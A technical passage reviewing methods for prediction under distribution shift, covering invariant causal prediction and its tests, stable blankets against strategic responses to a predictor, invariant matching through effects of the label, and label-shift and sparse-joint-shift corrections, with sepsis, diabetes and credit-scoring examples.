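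Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that their results also apply to existing variants of IRM, including REx. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods, including IRM and REx, on image datasets and found that none systematically beat ordinary training.

Kühne and colleagues warned that IRM can accept an unstable predictor if the analyst chooses the wrong loss. Suppose a covariate copies the label with an error rate of 10%, 20% and 30% in three training environments. In all three, the most accurate rule based on the covariate is to predict the label it shows, so IRM accepts that rule if the analyst measures accuracy. If the error rate is 80% in the test environment, the rule is right 20% of the time there, while a predictor based on the label's direct cause is right 75% of the time in every environment. Squared error or log loss would have revealed the problem, because the probability of the label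 given the covariate differs between the training environments.

### Causal features on real data

The largest test of whether causal features help in practice, Nastl and Hardt's *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), had discouraging results. It used 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Nastl and Hardt sorted the covariates by hand, using published research. For diabetes, they classed education, former smoking, sex and marital status as causal. A broader "arguably causal" group added covariates such as obesity and diet, which may both influence diabetes and be affected by it. They classed high blood pressure and high cholesterol as effects of diabetes.

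In all 16 tasks, models with all the covariates had the best accuracy in the new environments, within the margin of error. They tended to lose less accuracy between environments, significantly less in seven tasks. Adding effects of the label to the causal covariates improved accuracy in the new environments in all five tasks where some covariates were clearly effects of the label. IRM, REx and three related methods, which Nastl and Hardt could run on eight tasks, never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal covariates.

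The one exception to the general pattern is not evidence in favor of causal features. When predicting whether students would answer a question correctly, some models did better in the new environment without the covariate for the skill being tested, even though that skill almost certainly affects the answer.

One objection is that these benchmarks may not break the correlations an invariant predictor is meant to avoid. The diabetes task, for example, divides people by race, and diabetes presumably raises blood pressure in every group. If an effect of the label keeps its relation to the label, leaving it out only wastes information. Nastl and Hardt partly agree. They say their findings contradict the idea that such data meet the theory's assumptions, not the theory itself. In their simulations, causal features performed better only under strong shifts. They also suggest that proponents of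 causal methods should supply real benchmarks where these methods succeed.

The objection doesn't explain everything, though. In two of the five tasks with clear effects, models that used only the effects did extremely badly in the new environment, which suggests that some relations did change. Yet adding those effects to the causal covariates still helped. A second explanation is that the causal sets were far from complete. The income task had four causal covariates out of 23, and the hospital mortality task had five out of 7,491. In seven tasks, the causal models often did little more than predict the more common label. With so many causes missing, the causal sets were probably not invariant.

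Invariant sets have done better where experimenters deliberately broke the correlations. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues predicted the activity of yeast genes from other genes, and tested each model on a strain in which researchers had deleted one of the predictor genes. The ordinary pooled regression did well when the deleted gene was a cause of the target, but badly when it was merely correlated with the target, in which case predicting the average was comparatively good. Models based on estimated invariant sets gave reasonable predictions in both cases. On a dataset about schools, however, they were no better than pooling, perhaps because the schools didn't differ enough.

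### When people respond to the model

Using a model can also break the correlations it relies on. An insurer might find that a car's safety equipment and colour both help predict claims. If premiums depend on colour, buyers can choose a colour that is cheaper to insure without becoming safer drivers. Kühne and colleagues call this a prediction-intervention game, in which one side commits to a predictor and the other then changes some covariates to suit its own aims.

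A predictor based on direct causes is hard to game, since changing a cause also changes the label. But it may leave out useful information. Kühne and colleagues recommend a larger invariant set, the stable blanket, which contains:

- the direct causes of the label;
- those effects of the label that people can alter neither directly nor by altering another effect;
- the other direct causes of these effects.

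In any given environment, the stable blanket provably predicts at least as well as the direct causes alone. It also does at least as well when people respond to the predictor by trying either to maximize its error or to raise their own predicted value while incurring a penalty. If people have other aims, the direct causes can predict better, because the choice of predictor affects which environment people create. In one small example, the direct causes have a squared error of 0.22 and the stable blanket has 0.25.

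One test of the idea used a laboratory device that shines coloured light past a row of sensors. The label came from one sensor, and a simulated opponent chose among up to 49 ways of disturbing two others to lower the average prediction. Only the predictor that used every variable was easy to manipulate, and it had the largest error when the opponent had many options. A method given no information about the device's causal structure used data from three training environments to select the light settings and two undisturbed sensors. It had the lowest error except when the opponent's choices were most restricted. Based on the available causal diagram, one would have chosen the light settings alone, but these did worse, probably because background light affected all the sensors.

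Lenders in the United States have faced a real version of this game. Some companies sell authorized-user status on a stranger's well-kept credit card account, which improves the buyer's credit record without changing their habits. According to a 2013 study that Kühne and colleagues cite, one such account moves 28% of "subprime" borrowers into a higher credit category. In 2007 the scoring company FICO announced that it would ignore authorized-user accounts. Leaving them out doesn't significantly change the score's overall accuracy, but it makes the score less accurate for people with two or fewer accounts of their own. After warnings that the change might break a rule on accounts shared by spouses, FICO kept authorized-user accounts in the score but gave them less weight.

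## Testing for invariance when covariate means differ

The worst-case guarantee for invariant predictors helps only an analyst who has found an invariant set. The standard way to search for one is invariant causal prediction, which Peters and colleagues developed to find the causes of a label. Differences in covariate means can make its statistical test reject the right covariates or keep the wrong ones.

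### The algorithm and its guarantee

The method has three steps:

1. For every set of covariates, including the empty set, test whether the label has the same distribution given those covariates in all training environments.
2. Keep every set that the test does not reject at a chosen level, such as 5%.
3. Report the covariates that all the kept sets have in common.

*Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two environments. The only cause of the label is x₁, which has a logistic coefficient of 0.5. The mean of x₁ is 0 in the first environment and −1 in the second. The other covariate, x₂, is an effect of the label and equals the label plus standard normal noise, with 0.8 added in the second environment.

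| Covariates used | Log-odds of label 1, first environment | Log-odds of label 1, second environment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.5 |
| x₁ | 0.5x₁ | 0.5x₁ |
| x₂ | x₂ − 0.5 | x₂ − 1.8 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.5x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 | 0.5x₁ + x₂ − 1.3 |

Only the set {x₁} gives the same log-odds in both environments. With enough data, a valid test will usually keep only that set, and the method then reports x₁. Both covariates together predict the label better, but they are not an invariant set.

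The method guarantees that, with a probability of at least 95%, every covariate it reports is a direct cause of the label. If no training environment changes the label mechanism and no hidden cause interferes, the full set of direct causes is invariant, so a valid 5% test keeps it at least 95% of the time. The method reports only the covariates common to all kept sets, so whenever the test keeps the full set of direct causes, every reported covariate belongs to it. The guarantee holds however many sets are tested, because it depends only on the test of the full set of direct causes.

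This guarantee covers false causes, not missed ones, and it says nothing about the test environment, where the label mechanism may differ.

The reported covariates may not form an invariant set. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017) studied national fertility rates with continents as environments. Their test kept three sets with no covariate common to all three, so the method reported nothing. Yet each set contained either infant mortality or under-five mortality, which are so closely correlated that one can replace the other.

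They therefore used all the kept sets for prediction. They left out one continent at a time, predicted how fertility had changed in its countries between 1973 and 2008, and merged the intervals from the different sets. The merged intervals, with a nominal coverage guarantee of 80%, contained 88% of the actual changes, compared with 61% for a random forest that used every covariate. The random forest's intervals were typically much narrower, which probably explains part of the difference.

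### When the true causes fail the test

The guarantee requires a test that seldom rejects the true causes. One of the tests that Peters and colleagues propose fits a single regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals (outcome minus prediction) have the same mean and variance in every environment. If the regression has the wrong form, a shift in the covariate means can make this test reject the true causes, because the environments lie on different parts of the true curve.

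Suppose the outcome is x² plus noise with variance 1. In three environments of equal size, x is normally distributed with variance 1 and means of −2, 0 and 2. The pooled distribution of x is symmetric around zero, so the best-fitting straight line is flat at the overall average outcome of 11/3.

| Mean of x | Average outcome | Prediction | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5 | 11/3 | +4/3 |
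| 0 | 1 | 11/3 | −8/3 |
| 2 | 5 | 11/3 | +4/3 |

The average residual in the middle environment is 4 lower than in the other two. With just 20 cases per environment, that gap is about five standard errors, so the test rejects x even though x is the only cause and the mechanism never changed. The test also rejects the empty set, because the average outcomes differ. An analyst might conclude that the label mechanism varies between environments, when the only problem is that the regression lacks a squared term.

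With two environments, the same mistake can go unnoticed. If the means are 0 and 2, the pooled line is 2x + 1, which passes through the average outcome in both environments. The residuals have the same distribution in both, so the test keeps x. But in a new environment with a mean of −2, the line predicts an average outcome of −3, while the true average is 5. The same happens with any two equally sized environments whose covariates are normal with equal variances. For means a and b, the line through the two average outcomes has slope a + b, which is also the average of the slopes within the environments, 2a and 2b.

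Peters and colleagues' other test compares regressions fitted to different environments. It would detect the problem, since the slope is 0 at one mean and 4 at the other. But it would then reject the covariate x, when it should reject only the linear fit.

Using a logistic link for probit labels causes a much smaller error. In the earlier example, the true probability was Φ(x), with x equal to 0 or 1 in one environment and 2 or 3 in the other. A pooled logistic regression has an average residual of −0.003 in the first environment and +0.003 in the second. A test comparing these averages would need about 20,000 cases per environment to have a better-than-even chance of rejecting x. Kook and colleagues tried the opposite mismatch, fitting a probit to logistic labels. Their tests lost a little power but showed no clear excess of false causes.

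A wrong form can also make the method report an effect of the label as a cause. In an example by Heinze-Deml and colleagues, the environments shift only the mean of x₁, and

Y = x₁ + 0.5x₁² + noise,
x₂ = 0.5x₁² − x₁ + Y + noise.

All the noise terms are normal with the same variance. Given x₁, there are two equally precise estimates of Y: the value from its own equation, x₁ + 0.5x₁², and the value implied by x₂, which is x₂ − 0.5x₁² + x₁. The best prediction is their average, in which the squared terms cancel:

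Ŷ = x₁ + 0.5x₂.

This relation is linear and holds in every environment, while the relation between Y and x₁ alone is curved. A linear test therefore keeps only the set with both covariates, and the method reports x₂ as a cause. This happens only if the coefficients balance exactly, so it is probably rare.

With yes-or-no labels, a mean shift alone changes the residual variance, even for a perfect model. This happens at the cancer centre in the sepsis example, so a test for equal variances would wrongly reject immune status. For logistic regression, Peters and colleagues suggest comparing only the average residuals.

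### Tests for curved relations and yes-or-no labels

A flexible regression removes much of the dependence on a straight line, but no test works without assumptions. Heinze-Deml and colleagues cite a theorem by Shah and Peters: if the covariates are continuous, a test that never exceeds its stated rate of false rejections, whatever the distribution, has no useful power. They therefore compared six kinds of test in simulations. These are four of them:

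| Test | What it compares | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Residual distribution | Residuals of a pooled flexible regression in each environment | Can reject wrongly if the noise varies with the covariates |
| Target prediction | Errors in predicting the label with and without the environment | Misses a change in the noise variance alone |
| Environment prediction | Errors in predicting the environment with and without the label | Needs a near-optimal model for the environment |
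| Quantile prediction | How often outcomes exceed a predicted quantile in each environment | Can miss finely balanced changes in the noise |

Fitting a smooth additive regression and then comparing the residuals' location and spread across environments was consistently among the best tests. However, this method assumes additive noise, which yes-or-no labels don't have.

Kook and colleagues built two tests for such labels from transformation models, a family that includes logistic and probit regression. The analyst chooses the noise distribution, which determines the link function, and the model then describes how the label's distribution depends on the covariates.

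The Wald version adds the environment to the regression, both on its own and multiplied by each covariate, and tests whether the added coefficients are all zero. It had the most power in the simulations, but it assumes that the link function is correct and the index is linear. When one covariate had a wavy effect, the test rejected the true causes too often.

The covariance version works as follows:

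1. Fit the regression and subtract the predicted probability of label 1 from each label.
2. Predict the environment from the same covariates, for example with a random forest, and subtract that prediction from the environment's 0-or-1 code.
3. Test whether the two sets of residuals are correlated.

The second step gives some protection against a wrong curve. In the x² example, the flat line misses by x² − 11/3, which depends only on x. Among cases with the same x, the environment's residual averages zero if the analyst predicts the environment correctly. The product of the misfit and this residual then also averages zero, so the misfit no longer looks like a difference between environments. In practice both models have errors, and the test is reliable only if the product of those errors is small. Kook and colleagues' proof that the false-rejection rate approaches its stated level also assumes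 the right link and form.

A third option, taken from Diaz and colleagues, fits logistic regressions with and without the environment as a predictor and compares how well they rank cases with label 1 above cases with label 0. In simulations, it had about as much power as the covariance version.

### How often the tests reject the true causes

Strong mean shifts make it easy to tell which environment a case came from, which can undermine the tests. In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) measured how often several tests rejected the true causes. The simulations had numerical outcomes, ten covariates, five environments and 2,000 cases, and interventions moved covariate means up or down by 2. A valid test would have rejected the true causes 5% of the time.

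| Test | Linear mechanism | Curved, always rising | Curved, levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residuals compared among cases with similar fitted values | 49.3% | 50.0% | 24.0% |
| Generalised covariance measure | 100% | 100% | 97.3% |
| Richer regression, no grouping | 6.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% |
| Richer regression, cases grouped by covariates | 6.7% | 6.0% | 8.7% |

Grouping by fitted value fails because patients with the same prediction can have very different covariates. If the prediction is x₁ + x₂, a patient with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0 is in the same group as one with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2. The two patients may come from different environments, and the regression's error may be different for each.

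Kook and colleagues adapted a test called the generalised covariance measure. Patel blames its failure on lack of overlap, arguing that the error in predicting the environment doesn't vanish when the covariates almost determine the environment. But when Patel smoothed the regressions far less, the false-rejection rate fell from 100% to 13.3%, which suggests that heavy smoothing caused much of the problem.

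Kook and colleagues' better results don't necessarily conflict with Patel's. Most of their simulations counted how often the method reported a false cause. If the test rejects every set, the method reports no causes at all, so it can't report a false one. When they checked the rejection rate directly, with a mean shift of one standard deviation, it was close to 5%.

Patel's remedy fits a more flexible regression and groups cases with similar covariates. The test compares residuals between environments within each group and computes a p-value by shuffling the environment labels within the groups. Patel calls the test approximately calibrated, but with 150 simulations per mechanism, the false positive rate of 8.7% is about two standard errors too high. Chance could explain the rates of 6.7% and 6.0%.

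Grouping reduces the test's power. When Patel added an effect of the label to the true causes, the grouped test rejected the enlarged set only 28% of the time, compared with 86% without grouping. Patel argues that this does little harm if the analyst searches from small sets to large ones and stops at the first size at which a set passes. But an analyst who wants the most accurate invariant predictor would tend to choose the larger set, and the model could then predict poorly in a new environment because it relies on an effect of the label.

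### When non-invariant sets pass

A test can also keep a set because there are too few data to reveal a difference. Patel ran a search with 1,000 covariates, four of them causes, and first narrowed the candidates to ten. At a sample size of 500, the test kept on average 0.8 of the ten sets containing a single covariate, although none of those sets was invariant. The kept sets then had no covariate in common, so the method reported no causes. At a sample size of 2,000, the test kept none of the single-covariate sets.

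More data doesn't help if the environments are too similar. Patel proved that a set is invariant exactly when it contains every direct cause of the label and none of its direct or indirect effects, provided the environments meet two conditions. They must show a difference whenever the set omits a direct cause and whenever it includes an effect. The second condition failed in the earlier example where fever passed the test.

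Some tests can miss even a reversal in a coefficient's sign. Suppose a covariate has a logistic coefficient of +1 in one environment and −1 in another of equal size, and is standard normal in both. The pooled regression predicts a probability of one half for everyone, and the average residual is zero in both environments. Neither a comparison of average residuals nor the covariance test can detect the reversal, because the differences at positive and negative values of the covariate cancel. (Heinze-Deml and colleagues give a similar example with numerical outcomes.) The Wald test would detect it, because it lets the coefficient differ between environments. The other tests would also detect it if the covariate's mean were 1.5 in both environments, because label 1 would then be common in the first environment and rare in the second.

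When the method reports no causes, the analyst should therefore check which sets of covariates passed the invariance test. If none did, the label mechanism may have changed or the regression may have the wrong form. If nearly all did, the environments are probably too similar or there is too little data. Kook and colleagues applied their method to about ten real datasets and often found one of these two extremes. The method was more informative on data from 9,105 critically ill hospital patients, grouped by their number of other illnesses. There it identified age and cancer as causes of survival time.

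When the test rejects every set, software may not report an empty result. Peters and colleagues report no causes in this case, but Li and Goeman (2026), in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, report every covariate. The guarantee holds under either convention if the true causes are invariant. If the label mechanism has changed, software that follows Li and Goeman could present every covariate as a cause.

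Li and Goeman also get more information from the same tests by offering weaker guarantees. In one simulated dataset, the original method found a single cause at 80% confidence. Their method also found that at least three covariates in a particular group of four were causes, without identifying which ones.

Peters and colleagues suggest a way to tolerate a changed label mechanism in a few training environments. If the analyst believes that the mechanism has changed in at most one of ten hospitals, a set of covariates passes when the test accepts it for all ten hospitals or for at least one group of nine. This keeps the test from rejecting the true causes because of one unusual hospital, but it also gives every non-invariant set more chances to pass.

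## Predicting through an effect of the label

When the label mechanism changes between environments, there is usually no invariant set, but the label's effect on another variable may stay the same. If a hospital starts giving preventive antibiotics, fewer patients get sepsis, yet sepsis may cause fever as often as before. The hospital can then learn something about the new risk of sepsis from the share of patients with a fever, even before it has recorded any diagnoses.

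### The linear case

Du and Xiang developed this idea for numerical labels and linear equations. In their simplest example, X₁ and X₂ cause Y, while X₃ is an effect of Y and X₁:

Y = aX₁ + X₂ + noise,
X₃ = Y + X₁ + noise.

X₁, X₂ and both noise terms are independent and standard normal. The coefficient a differs between environments, and the analyst doesn't know its value in the test environment.

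The three covariates give two equally precise estimates of Y. One is aX₁ + X₂, from the label's own equation, and the other is X₃ − X₁, from the effect. The best prediction is their average:

Ŷ = ½(a − 1)X₁ + ½X₂ + ½X₃.

This formula contains the unknown a. But a also affects how the covariates relate to each other. Inserting the first equation into the second shows that the average of X₃ for given values of X₁ and X₂ is

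M = (a + 1)X₁ + X₂.

The analyst can estimate M in the test environment by regressing X₃ on X₁ and X₂, which requires no labels. The best prediction can then be written without a:

½M − X₁ + ½X₃ = ½(a + 1)X₁ + ½X₂ − X₁ + ½X₃ = Ŷ.

Du and Xiang call this kind of relation an invariant matching property. Under this property, the best linear prediction of the label is a weighted sum of the covariates and a prediction of one covariate from others, and the weights are the same in every environment.

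Suppose a is 1 in a training environment and −3 in the test environment, and a test case has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = −2. The best formula for the training environment predicts −1. In the test environment M is −2, so matching predicts −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, which is the best possible prediction there.

Two training environments are enough to learn the weights if M differs between them. In a single environment, M is a weighted sum of X₁ and X₂, so a regression can't separate its contribution from theirs. Differences between training environments are therefore useful here, although they prevent the search for an invariant set from succeeding.

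The weights of one half also depend on the noise. If the label's noise becomes more variable in the test environment, X₃ should get more weight and the relation fails. The simpler relation M − X₁ = aX₁ + X₂ still holds, and it gives the best prediction from the causes alone. Du and Xiang found another matching relation that predicts X₂ instead of X₃, but it fails if the mean or variance of X₂ shifts.

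### A label with two values

Goddard and colleagues derived a version for yes-or-no labels. Let Z be an effect of the label and x the values of the other inputs. In the test environment, q(x) is the probability of label 1 and m(x) is the average of Z among cases with inputs x. Among those with label 1 the average is h₁(x), and among those with label 0 it is h₀(x). By the law of total expectation, the overall average is the average of the two groups, weighted by their shares:

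m(x) = q(x)·h₁(x) + (1 − q(x))·h₀(x).

Solving for q(x) gives

q(x) = (m(x) − h₀(x)) / (h₁(x) − h₀(x)).

The analyst estimates m(x) from the unlabelled test data. If h₀(x) and h₁(x) are the same in every environment, the analyst can estimate them from the labelled training data. For example, suppose that at some x the effect averages 2 for label 0 and 5 for label 1 in training, and 4.1 overall in the test environment. The probability of label 1 at that x in the test environment is then (4.1 − 2)/(5 − 2) = 0.7.

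In the sepsis example, 90% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others have a fever. After the new hospital introduces preventive antibiotics, 26% of its patients with weakened immune systems have a fever, compared with 58% in training. The formula gives a sepsis risk of (0.26 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 20%, which is correct. With 100 such patients, this estimate has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points. Estimating the risk from diagnoses of the same 100 patients would give a standard error of 4 points, so each unlabelled patient provides about half as much information as a labelled one.

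The formula uses the average fever rate among similar patients, not the patient's own reading. Once the hospital has collected enough readings, it can therefore estimate a new patient's risk before any fever appears.

The derivation doesn't assume a logistic or probit model, because q(x) is the share of cases with label 1 at x. In the earlier reversal example, a typical test case had x = −1.5, and the old model predicted 0.10 when the true probability was 0.95. If the effect averages 2 for label 0 and 5 for label 1, its test average at that x would be 4.86, and the formula would return 0.95. If the labels followed a probit with the same index, the average would be 4.996 and the formula would return 0.999. The analyst wouldn't have to know which model was correct, or even that the coefficient had changed sign.

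This is also why matching avoids the earlier impossibility argument, which relied on two test environments with opposite labels and identical covariates. With this effect, the average is 4.1 when the probability is 0.7 and 2.9 when it is 0.3, so the covariates differ.

### What the formula requires

The method has four requirements:

- The analyst has unlabelled test data that include the effect.
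- Given the label and the other inputs, the effect has the same average in every environment. The spread of its noise may change.
- That average differs between the two labels, so that the gap h₁(x) − h₀(x) is not zero.
- The inputs include the effect's other direct causes and exclude anything that the effect itself influences.

To see why the effect's other causes matter, suppose Z = 2 + 3Y + W + noise, where W is unrelated to the label and averages 0 in training and 0.9 in the test environment. If the true probability is 0.7, the test average of Z is 5.0. An analyst who leaves out W would conclude that the probability is 1.

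Hidden causes of the label do not cause this problem. If a hidden cause shifts, it changes q(x), and m(x) changes accordingly. Goddard and Xiang show that matching still works unless the hidden cause also affects Z directly. This is an advantage over invariant sets, whose invariance a hidden cause can easily break.

A cause of the label generally can't replace the effect, because the cause's average given the label depends on the label mechanism. In the training hospitals, 60% of patients with sepsis have weakened immune systems, but only 33% do once the antibiotics are in use.

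The gap can also vanish at particular inputs. In an example by Goddard and colleagues, the effect averages γ₁x₁ for label 1 and γ₀x₁ for label 0, so the gap is (γ₁ − γ₀)x₁. The formula becomes 0/0 at x₁ = 0, and any estimate is very unstable near that point.

### Choosing the effect from data

An analyst who doesn't know which covariates are effects of the label can search for them. Goddard and colleagues consider every pair of a candidate effect and a set of other inputs, and proceed as follows:

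1. Regress the candidate effect on the inputs in the pooled training data, separately for cases with label 1 and label 0.
2. For each label and each training environment, use a t-test to compare the average residual in that environment with the average in the others.
3. Keep the pair if no test finds a significant difference, after a correction for the number of tests.
4. Among the remaining pairs, drop those that predict the training labels poorly.
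5. For each pair that is left, regress the effect on the inputs in the test data to estimate m(x), and apply the formula.
6. Average the resulting predictions.

With 15 covariates there are 245,760 pairs, so the search soon becomes slow.

The test compares only average residuals, so it has the weakness described in the previous section and can accept an effect whose relation to an input reverses between environments. Goddard and colleagues also observed that nonlinear versions of the test can accept pairs that aren't invariant.

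Du and Xiang's search for linear relations has similar problems. In simulations where only the label's equation changed, an average of 96% of the accepted relations predicted a covariate that met the theoretical conditions, but only 75% used inputs that met them. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so some of the other relations may still have been valid. Averaging over many relations also reduces the influence of invalid ones.

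### Small gaps and wrong curves

The formula divides by the gap, so a small gap magnifies errors. An error of 0.1 in the test average changes the probability by 0.03 when the gap is 3 and by 0.33 when the gap is 0.3.

A smaller gap requires more data. Suppose the training averages are exactly right, the effect's noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the true probability is 0.7. To estimate the probability at one value of x with a standard error of 0.05, the analyst needs about 130 test cases if the gap is 3 and about 4,500 if it is 0.3.

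Estimates can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the training averages are 2 and 5 and the test average is 5.6, the formula gives 1.2. The cause may be chance, a changed effect or a regression with the wrong form. Limiting the estimate to 1 produces a valid probability but hides a possible problem.

Choosing the wrong form for m(x) is a particular risk because m(x) is curved like the label mechanism. Suppose the effect averages 2 and 5 for the two labels, the test labels follow a logistic model with a coefficient of 2, and x is standard normal. A straight line fitted to the effect implies a probability of about 0.50 + 0.30x. At x = 2 this is 1.11, while the true probability is 0.98. The predicted labels are still right in this example, but the probabilities are not. Goddard and colleagues therefore also tried a generalized additive model, which fits a smooth curve for each input.

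A covariate mean shift can also cause errors, because the analyst learns h₀ and h₁ only where there are training data. Suppose h₀ is x² and h₁ is x² + 3. As in the earlier x² example, straight lines fitted near x = 1 are about 4 too low at x = 3, so they give 5 and 8 instead of 9 and 12. If the true probability there is 0.2, the test average is 9.6, and the formula returns a probability of 1.53. So matching removes the need for the right link function, but the analyst still needs the right form for the effect.

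### When the effect's own mechanism changes

The most serious failure may give no warning. Suppose the new hospital doesn't use preventive antibiotics but gives fever-lowering drugs early, so that only 30% of its patients with sepsis have a fever. The risk for patients with weakened immune systems is still 60%, and 22% of them have a fever. The formula estimates their risk as (0.22 − 0.10)/0.80 = 15%. It estimates the other patients' risk as 2.5% instead of 10%.

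Both estimates look plausible but are badly wrong. The old pooled model, which ignores fever, would have been exactly right. Nobody can detect the mistake from the test records alone, because a real fall in risk to 15% and 2.5% would produce the same fever rates. Detecting it requires knowing whether the hospital changed how it prevents sepsis or how it treats fever.

A second effect of sepsis would offer a partial check. If fever predicts a 15% risk of sepsis and a blood marker predicts 60%, the relation between sepsis and at least one of them has changed. The algorithm averages the predictions, which would give 37.5% and hide the disagreement.

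Du and Xiang tested how quickly their linear method deteriorates when the effect's equation also changes. They changed every other variable's equation as well, and gradually increased the changes to the effect's coefficients, mean and noise variance. Mild changes barely changed the median error, but the errors soon varied much more between simulated datasets, so an analyst with a single dataset can't rely on getting the median result.

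### More than two labels

In November 2026, Goddard and Xiang extended the method to labels with any number of values. Their starting point is a property they call environment-label separation:

P(Y = y | x) = ρ_y(x, ψ(x)).

The function ρ_y is the same in every environment, so the analyst can learn it from the training data. The function ψ may differ between environments but doesn't depend on the label, so the analyst can estimate it from unlabelled test data. In the two-label case, ψ(x) is the test average m(x), and ρ₁ subtracts h₀(x) and divides by the gap.

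As written, the definition excludes nothing, since ψ(x) could list the true label probabilities. It is useful only if the analyst can compute ψ from the covariates alone, and Goddard and Xiang show how to do this with effects of the label.

With L possible labels, there are L probabilities to find. They must sum to one, which gives one equation, and each effect gives another, so the analyst needs L − 1 effects. Here is an invented example with three labels and two effects at a fixed x:

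| | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of effect A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Average of effect B | 2 | 6 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Sum of probabilities | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The three label columns form a matrix V(x), and the last column is ψ(x). If u(x) is the list of label probabilities, then

ψ(x) = V(x)·u(x), and therefore u(x) = V(x)⁻¹·ψ(x).

Effect B averages 6 for label 2 and 2 for labels 1 and 3, so 2 + 4u₂ = 3.2 and label 2 has probability u₂ = 0.3. The other two rows then give probabilities of 0.5 for label 1 and 0.2 for label 3.

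Effect A alone would not be enough, because probabilities of 0.3, 0.7 and 0 would also give it an average of 2.4 but make a different label the most likely. Adding a second effect that averaged 2, 4 and 6 wouldn't help, because its average would always be one higher than effect A's. V(x) would then have no inverse, which is the equivalent of a zero gap.

If there are too few effects, Goddard and Xiang suggest assuming that the test labels follow a multinomial logistic model, the extension of logistic regression to several labels. The analyst then looks for the coefficients that best reproduce the effects' test averages. This can work with a single effect, but it requires the kind of assumption about the link that matching avoids.

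Their algorithm scores every pair of a set of effects and a set of inputs, and keeps the pair with the lowest score. The score adds two parts:

- The estimated error rate in the test environment, which is one minus the average estimated probability of the chosen label.
- A penalty that grows when the effects' average residuals differ between training environments. Cross-validation over those environments sets its weight.

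The first part is only as accurate as the probabilities it uses. At the hospital with the fever-lowering drugs, the method would predict no sepsis for anyone and estimate an error rate of 5%, but the true rate would be 20%. Unless the analyst limits the estimates to between 0 and 1, a probability of 1.2 would count as an error rate of −20%. The score can therefore favour pairs with small gaps, because they are more likely to produce extreme estimates.

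### The bound on the test error

Goddard and Xiang also prove an upper bound on the test error of the chosen pair. In simplified notation, it says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

error of chosen pair ≤ error of best pair + A + Λ + E + Γ.

The best pair is the one with the lowest test error among those whose effects really are invariant.

**Term A** measures the change in the effects, which is how much V(x)⁻¹ differs between a training environment and the test environment for the chosen pair. It is zero if the effects depend on the label in the same way in both environments. Nothing in the training data limits its size, so the bound gives no guarantee for the hospital that changed its fever treatment.

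Λ is the penalty for the best pair. It should be small with enough data and well-fitting regressions, because the average residuals of an invariant pair should agree across training environments.

**E, the estimation error,** is twice the largest combined error in V(x)⁻¹ and the test averages, over all pairs and inputs. The bound multiplies the error in the test averages by a number that, for two labels, is at least one divided by the smallest gap. If some candidate pair has a gap of 0.3 and its test average is off by 0.1, E is at least 0.67, even if the algorithm never chooses that pair.

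Γ is the sampling error. One part of it grows with the flexibility of the candidate models, and the other shrinks as the number of test cases increases. With 1,000 test cases, 95% confidence and a loss of at most 1, the second part is about 0.09.

The bound shows which errors matter, but in practice it may often exceed one and so give no information about the actual error rate. It also assumes that V(x) has an inverse for every candidate pair. A covariate unrelated to the label violates this assumption, because its average is the same for every label. Goddard and Xiang also note as a limitation that the theory requires exactly invariant effects, while real mechanisms may drift slightly.

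### Label-shift correction and sparse joint shift

Label-shift correction, an older method, uses the same equation. Under label shift, the analyst can use an existing model's predictions as the effect and leave out all other inputs.

For example, if a sepsis model flags every patient with a weakened immune system, and it flags 40% of patients in a new hospital, the correction gives the earlier label-shift estimate that 60% have sepsis.

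The correction fails when the label mechanism changes. At the hospital with preventive antibiotics, 20% of patients still have weakened immune systems, so the method estimates that 20% have sepsis, as before, when the true share is 12%. Using fever instead would have given the right answer, since 19.6% of patients there have a fever and (0.196 − 0.10)/0.80 = 12%.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, proposed a broader assumption, sparse joint shift. The label and a few covariates may shift together, but the other covariates keep the same distribution given the label and those few. In their example, a company's customers become more likely to leave in some states and less likely in others, but the distribution of their other characteristics stays the same given their state and whether they leave. Label shift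 is the special case in which no covariates shift with the label.

Matching requires a slightly weaker assumption, because only the average of the effect must stay the same, not its whole distribution. Chen and colleagues also have a different purpose, which is to find out how well an existing model performs in the test environment. They look for weights, depending on the label and a few covariates, that make the training covariates resemble the test covariates. The weighted training errors then estimate the test error.

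In one experiment they used records of COVID-19 tests to simulate a new variant. The share of positive tests was 40% in both age groups in training, and rose to 80% among older people and 50% among younger people. The model's accuracy changed by 15.5 percentage points, and their method estimated a change of 16.7. A label-shift method estimated 26.3, and a covariate-shift method estimated 1.6.

The advantage was smaller on real shifts between states or years. In predicting employment, their method's typical error in estimating the accuracy change was about 3 points, compared with 5.2 for both older methods. In predicting insurance coverage, the two versions of their method had errors of 1.7 and 2.2 points, compared with 2.1 for the label-shift method. The label-shift method did slightly better when only the label frequencies shifted.

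Goddard and Xiang point out that Chen and colleagues don't provide a way to estimate the label probabilities. But sparse joint shift does determine them, as Tasche (2023), in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*, shows with a correction formula. Let p(x) and q(x) be the old and new probabilities of label 1 given the covariates that shift. To include the remaining covariates, the analyst starts from the old probabilities given all covariates and takes two steps:

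1. Multiply the old probability of label 1 by q(x)/p(x), and that of label 0 by (1 − q(x))/(1 − p(x)).
2. Rescale the two results so that they sum to one.

At the hospital with preventive antibiotics, matching gives a sepsis risk of 20% for patients with weakened immune systems. Tasche's formula corrects the risk implied by the training data from 93% to 69% for such a patient with a fever, and from 14% to 3% for one without. Matching and the correction formula therefore work well together, as long as fever depends on sepsis as it did in the training data.

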